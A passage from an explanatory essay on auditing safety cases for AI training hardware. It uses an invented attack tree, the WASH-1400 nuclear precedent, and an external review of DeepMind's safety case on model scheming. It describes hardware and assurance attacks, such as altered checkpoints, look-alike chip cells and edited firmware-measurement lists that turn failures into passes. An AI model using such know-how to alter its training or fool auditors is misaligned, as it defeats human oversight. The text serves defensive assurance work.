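Suppose the developer in the earlier attack-tree example has added the missing branch for storage servers and wants the auditor to sign this claim: "No listed or foreseeable attack alters the run unnoticed." Some of its terms need definitions before evidence can support or refute the claim. An attack is foreseeable if it appears in a named catalogue or if the red team or either of two separate teams found it. It alters the run if it changes the weights by more than honest machines would, and it goes unnoticed if nobody reports it before the model's release. All the evidence below is invented.

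| Part of the case | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Side-claim | The tree contains every foreseeable attack | Catalogue comparison, the two teams' lists, the red team's report |
| Chips and network | Countermeasures prevent or reveal the listed attacks | Calculations repeated on another supplier's chips, records from network taps |
| Firmware | Countermeasures prevent or reveal the listed attacks | Signed measurements, and tests in which servers rejected altered firmware |
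| Storage | Countermeasures prevent or reveal the listed attacks | A hash of each checkpoint, checked before the run resumes |
| Alarms | Someone who can stop the release sees every alarm in time | A drill with a planted alteration |

A reviewer doubts the storage claim because the storage server computes the hash, so an attacker who controls that server could alter the checkpoint before hashing it. The developer agrees and changes the system so that the training servers compute the hash before the checkpoint leaves them. Testers then alter 50 checkpoints on the storage servers, and the system rejects all 50. This answers the doubt only for alterations of the kind the testers tried, and the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the system misses fewer than about 6 per cent of those.

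Another reviewer doubts the claim about chips. The foundry could swap logic cells for look-alikes, like those the 2026 reanalysis of chip images revealed, and routine inspection would not detect the change. The developer cannot rule this out and proposes to accept the risk, because the altered chips would give different results from the other supplier's chips. But the developer repeats only 5 per cent of the calculations on the other supplier's chips. An attacker who had to corrupt 100 calculations would escape detection less than 1 per cent of the time, but one who needed to corrupt only one would escape 95 per cent of the time. The written acceptance should therefore include the assumption that a useful alteration takes many corrupted calculations. The head of hardware signs the acceptance and enters it in the register of exclusions. The auditor judges whether the justification is sound,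 but the developer remains responsible for the risk.

The doubt about firmware remains because the auditor cannot tell whether the signed measurements cover the firmware of each server's data processing unit. The vendor will not release the list of measured components. Nobody has shown that an attack would work or that the measurements would reveal one. The firmware claim is therefore unsupported, and so is the top claim, which the auditor cannot sign. A narrower claim that excludes attacks through these units is still possible.

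Bloomfield and colleagues also estimate the doubt in a claim by adding up the doubts in the claims beneath it, including the side-claim. If the vendor released its list and the auditor then had 2 per cent doubt about each of the four claims and 10 per cent about the side-claim (these figures are also invented), the total would be 18 per cent. Halving the doubt about all four claims would reduce the total only to 14 per cent. They use such figures to decide where more work would help, but base the verdict itself on the logic of the case.

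### The nuclear reactor precedent

Reactor engineers faced the question of completeness in the 1970s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study that estimated how often a reactor core would melt. It used fault trees and event trees (which trace what can follow from an initial failure). The study team examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. After a long controversy, the commission appointed a group to review the study.

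In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but the study badly flawed. They wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building such trees, and that what matters is being able to show "with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are omitted". They counted an omission as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. Leaving the storage servers out of the invented tree meets that standard, because adding them raised the risk from 7.8 to 17.0 per cent.

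The group had some evidence that the omissions were small. Nobody had yet found a new accident sequence that doubled the estimate, and several hundred reactor-years of operation had produced no clear warning of one, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Even so, some members had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up, while others thought unknown sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to such a complex system with high confidence. The group printed his dissent in footnotes, which is a good model for an audit team that cannot agree.

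The nuclear standard applies only partly to attacks. An overlooked accident adds little risk if it is rare, but an attacker looks for the weakest part of the system. A clean operating record isn't reassuring either, because a successful covert attack would not appear in it. An auditor should ask whether any omitted attack is likely to be easier than the easiest listed one. A red team can provide some evidence on that.

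Lewis and colleagues most harshly criticised how WASH-1400 handled failures that share a cause. WASH-1400 had to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods would fail together. If one rod fails 1 time in 10,000 and the failures are independent, all three fail 1 time in 10^12. If 1 failure in 100 affects all three, the figure is 1 in a million. WASH-1400 multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. The reviewers said that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind" and preferred to give the upper and lower bounds. An auditor who does not know how far two countermeasures depend on each other can also give upper and lower bounds on the chance that both fail.

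They also criticised the summary of WASH-1400, by far its most widely read part, for not sufficiently emphasising the uncertainties, and noted that people had misused the summary in debates about reactor safety. People will also read an audit verdict without its annexes, so its limits have to be in the same paragraph as its conclusion.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later published a handbook on fault trees, as the group had recommended. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry began to use this kind of risk assessment after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. WASH-1400 had already identified small leaks, operating disturbances and human error as important, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect this. Too few people had acted on these dangers before the accident, which happened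 six months after the review and involved all three.

### The argument over safety cases for AI

Safety cases also come from the nuclear industry. British regulators adopted them in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale, and other industries followed after accidents of their own (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Their reputation is mixed. An inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod warned that a safety case can become a paper exercise, and critics note the lack of robust evidence that safety cases work.

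In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed safety cases for the most capable AI systems. The developer would write the case, an independent party would review it, and a board or regulator would then decide. They argued that an explicit argument makes flaws in a risk assessment easier to find.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the practice. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case covers a system from early design to retirement. Safety cases for frontier AI mostly consist of an argument, made shortly before release, that tests found nothing dangerous. But an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it stayed in the air during tests. Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers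 who adopt none of the older industries' techniques cannot cite those industries' experience as a reason to use safety cases.

None of the criticised researchers appears to have published a direct reply by early December 2026, but their earlier papers address some of the criticisms. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a safety case covering all risks over a system's whole life did not seem feasible for a frontier model, and offered their template as a building block. Feakins and colleagues criticise that template for giving evidence but no argument for one claim, that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues reason that nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer should show that it monitors for them, will revise the case when one appears, and can respond effectively.

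That approach also makes sense for unforeseen attacks on hardware, but the response is often weaker because nobody can patch a malicious circuit the way a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers. Goemans and colleagues make a similar point about models with public weights, which nobody can recall and which may need more foresight as a result.

The main objection of Feakins and colleagues is hard to avoid for training hardware, because someone may attack the hardware years before the first training run. The invented case above has this weakness because it describes the machines only during one run. It would need further claims about their manufacture, shipping and repair.

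### Independence and access

The best public test of outside review concerns Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) report that six reviewers each spent about a day a week reviewing the case for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft.

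The reviewers listed their own routes to severe harm and compared them with DeepMind's argument, which assumed that a harmful model would need the stealth of a top human expert. They found counterexamples in which nobody hid anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million. The reviewers could find the flaw in the stealth assumption because DeepMind had published its argument. But the argument did not define "severe harm", so they had to supply a definition, and they couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google.

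An auditor of training hardware often lacks the chip layouts, the firmware's source code and the list of measured components, because the vendor holds them and the developer may not have them either. The auditor can read them at the vendor's premises and publish only a conclusion, or can choose the attacks and watch while the vendor runs the tests. Readers have to trust the auditor in the first arrangement and the vendor's equipment in the second, so the verdict should say which was used. If the vendor refuses both, the doubt remains unresolved.

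The contract should also protect the auditor's independence. The vendor may need to remove secret details from the report, but it should have no power to change the verdict or delay it indefinitely. The auditor should not have designed any of the countermeasures, and the fee should not depend on the result. For the reactor review, the commission chose past critics and defenders of the study, along with people new to the dispute. Lewis told the commission's chairman that the commissioners had never tried to influence the review group.

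An auditor's independence is of little use if they do not understand the case they sign. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that time pressure and AI-generated documents can produce a coherent case that nobody really understands. They propose that the decision-maker sign a separate statement of what they understand, what they do not, and whether the gaps matter. They have drafted tests for such statements but have not yet tried them on anyone. An auditor could start the statement by listing the findings they accepted on a colleague's or supplier's word.

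The same study identifies attacks on the assurance process as a risk. Anyone who can edit the list of accepted firmware measurements or the stored test results can turn a failure into a pass without touching the cluster, so those files belong in the attack tree.

### Graded wordings

| Wording | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Every listed attack has a countermeasure" | A trace from each leaf to a countermeasure | The countermeasures may not work |
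| "The countermeasures worked in the tests described" | Results for the versions in use, false-alarm rates, and who chose the attacks | Several may fail together |
| "Every listed route to the goal meets a countermeasure that worked in tests" | All minimal attack sets, with shared keys, suppliers and staff included as leaves | The list may omit a route |
| "The searches described found no further attack in scope by this date" | Results of each search, and the share of deliberately deleted branches that reviewers noticed | There may be attacks that nobody thought of |
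| "The threat model is complete relative to model M" | The published model M, a proof that no split in the tree loses an attack, and reasons to believe that M represents the cluster | M may leave out part of the cluster |

The first three wordings are about countermeasures and the last two are about the list, so they don't form a single scale, and a useful verdict combines one of each. An author can easily justify "complete relative to model M" by making M very small. A thorough search of the real cluster may therefore be worth more than a proof about five states, even though that wording sounds the strongest. No evidence supports calling a threat model complete without qualification.

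For the invented developer, the auditors could sign this:

> The auditors examined the threat model for one training run on one cluster, considering only the attackers it defines. Every listed attack has a countermeasure that worked in the tests in Annex A. The auditors give no opinion on attacks through the data processing units, because the vendor withheld the information needed. The developer has accepted the risk of chip alterations that inspection cannot reveal. The auditors found three missing attacks, which the developer has added. Reviewers noticed only six of the ten branches that the auditors had deleted from a test copy, so other attacks may still be missing. This verdict expires after six months, or earlier if an event listed in Annex B occurs.

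### When to reopen the audit

Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case has an expiry condition. It allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model and for a limited amount of further training. Beyond either limit, the developer has to write a new case. The equivalent for hardware is a limit on the cost of attacks. If a threat model excludes physical attacks because they need $100,000 of equipment (an invented figure), the exclusion lapses when someone demonstrates one with $1,000 of equipment.

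| Event | What the auditor rechecks |
|---|---|
| Researchers publish a new class of attack | Whether a leaf covers the affected component and the effect, and whether other components share the weakness |
| The developer changes supplier | Leaves for manufacture and shipping, and any countermeasure that relied on two suppliers being independent |
| A firmware version changes | Every test on the old version, and the list of accepted measurements |
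| An inspection fails | All evidence from that machine since its last clean inspection, and other machines of the same model |
| The purpose of the audit changes | The whole scope, for instance if a regulator starts to rely on a verdict written for the owner |

Most of these events do not require a new audit. If each test result is recorded with the firmware version it applies to, an update leaves only the claims based on that result unsupported until someone repeats the test. A server with ten kinds of firmware, each updated four times a year (invented numbers), would need 40 rounds of repeat tests a year, so the developer has good reason to automate them. A change of supplier can weaken the case more. If the invented developer started buying all its chips from one company, it would lose the repeated calculations that justified accepting the risk of look-alike cells.

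A failed inspection also casts doubt on verdicts already issued, since the machine may have been compromised when the auditor tested it. The developer is usually the first to know and has the most to lose by reporting it. The contract should therefore set a deadline for reporting failures and give the auditor direct access to the inspection records.
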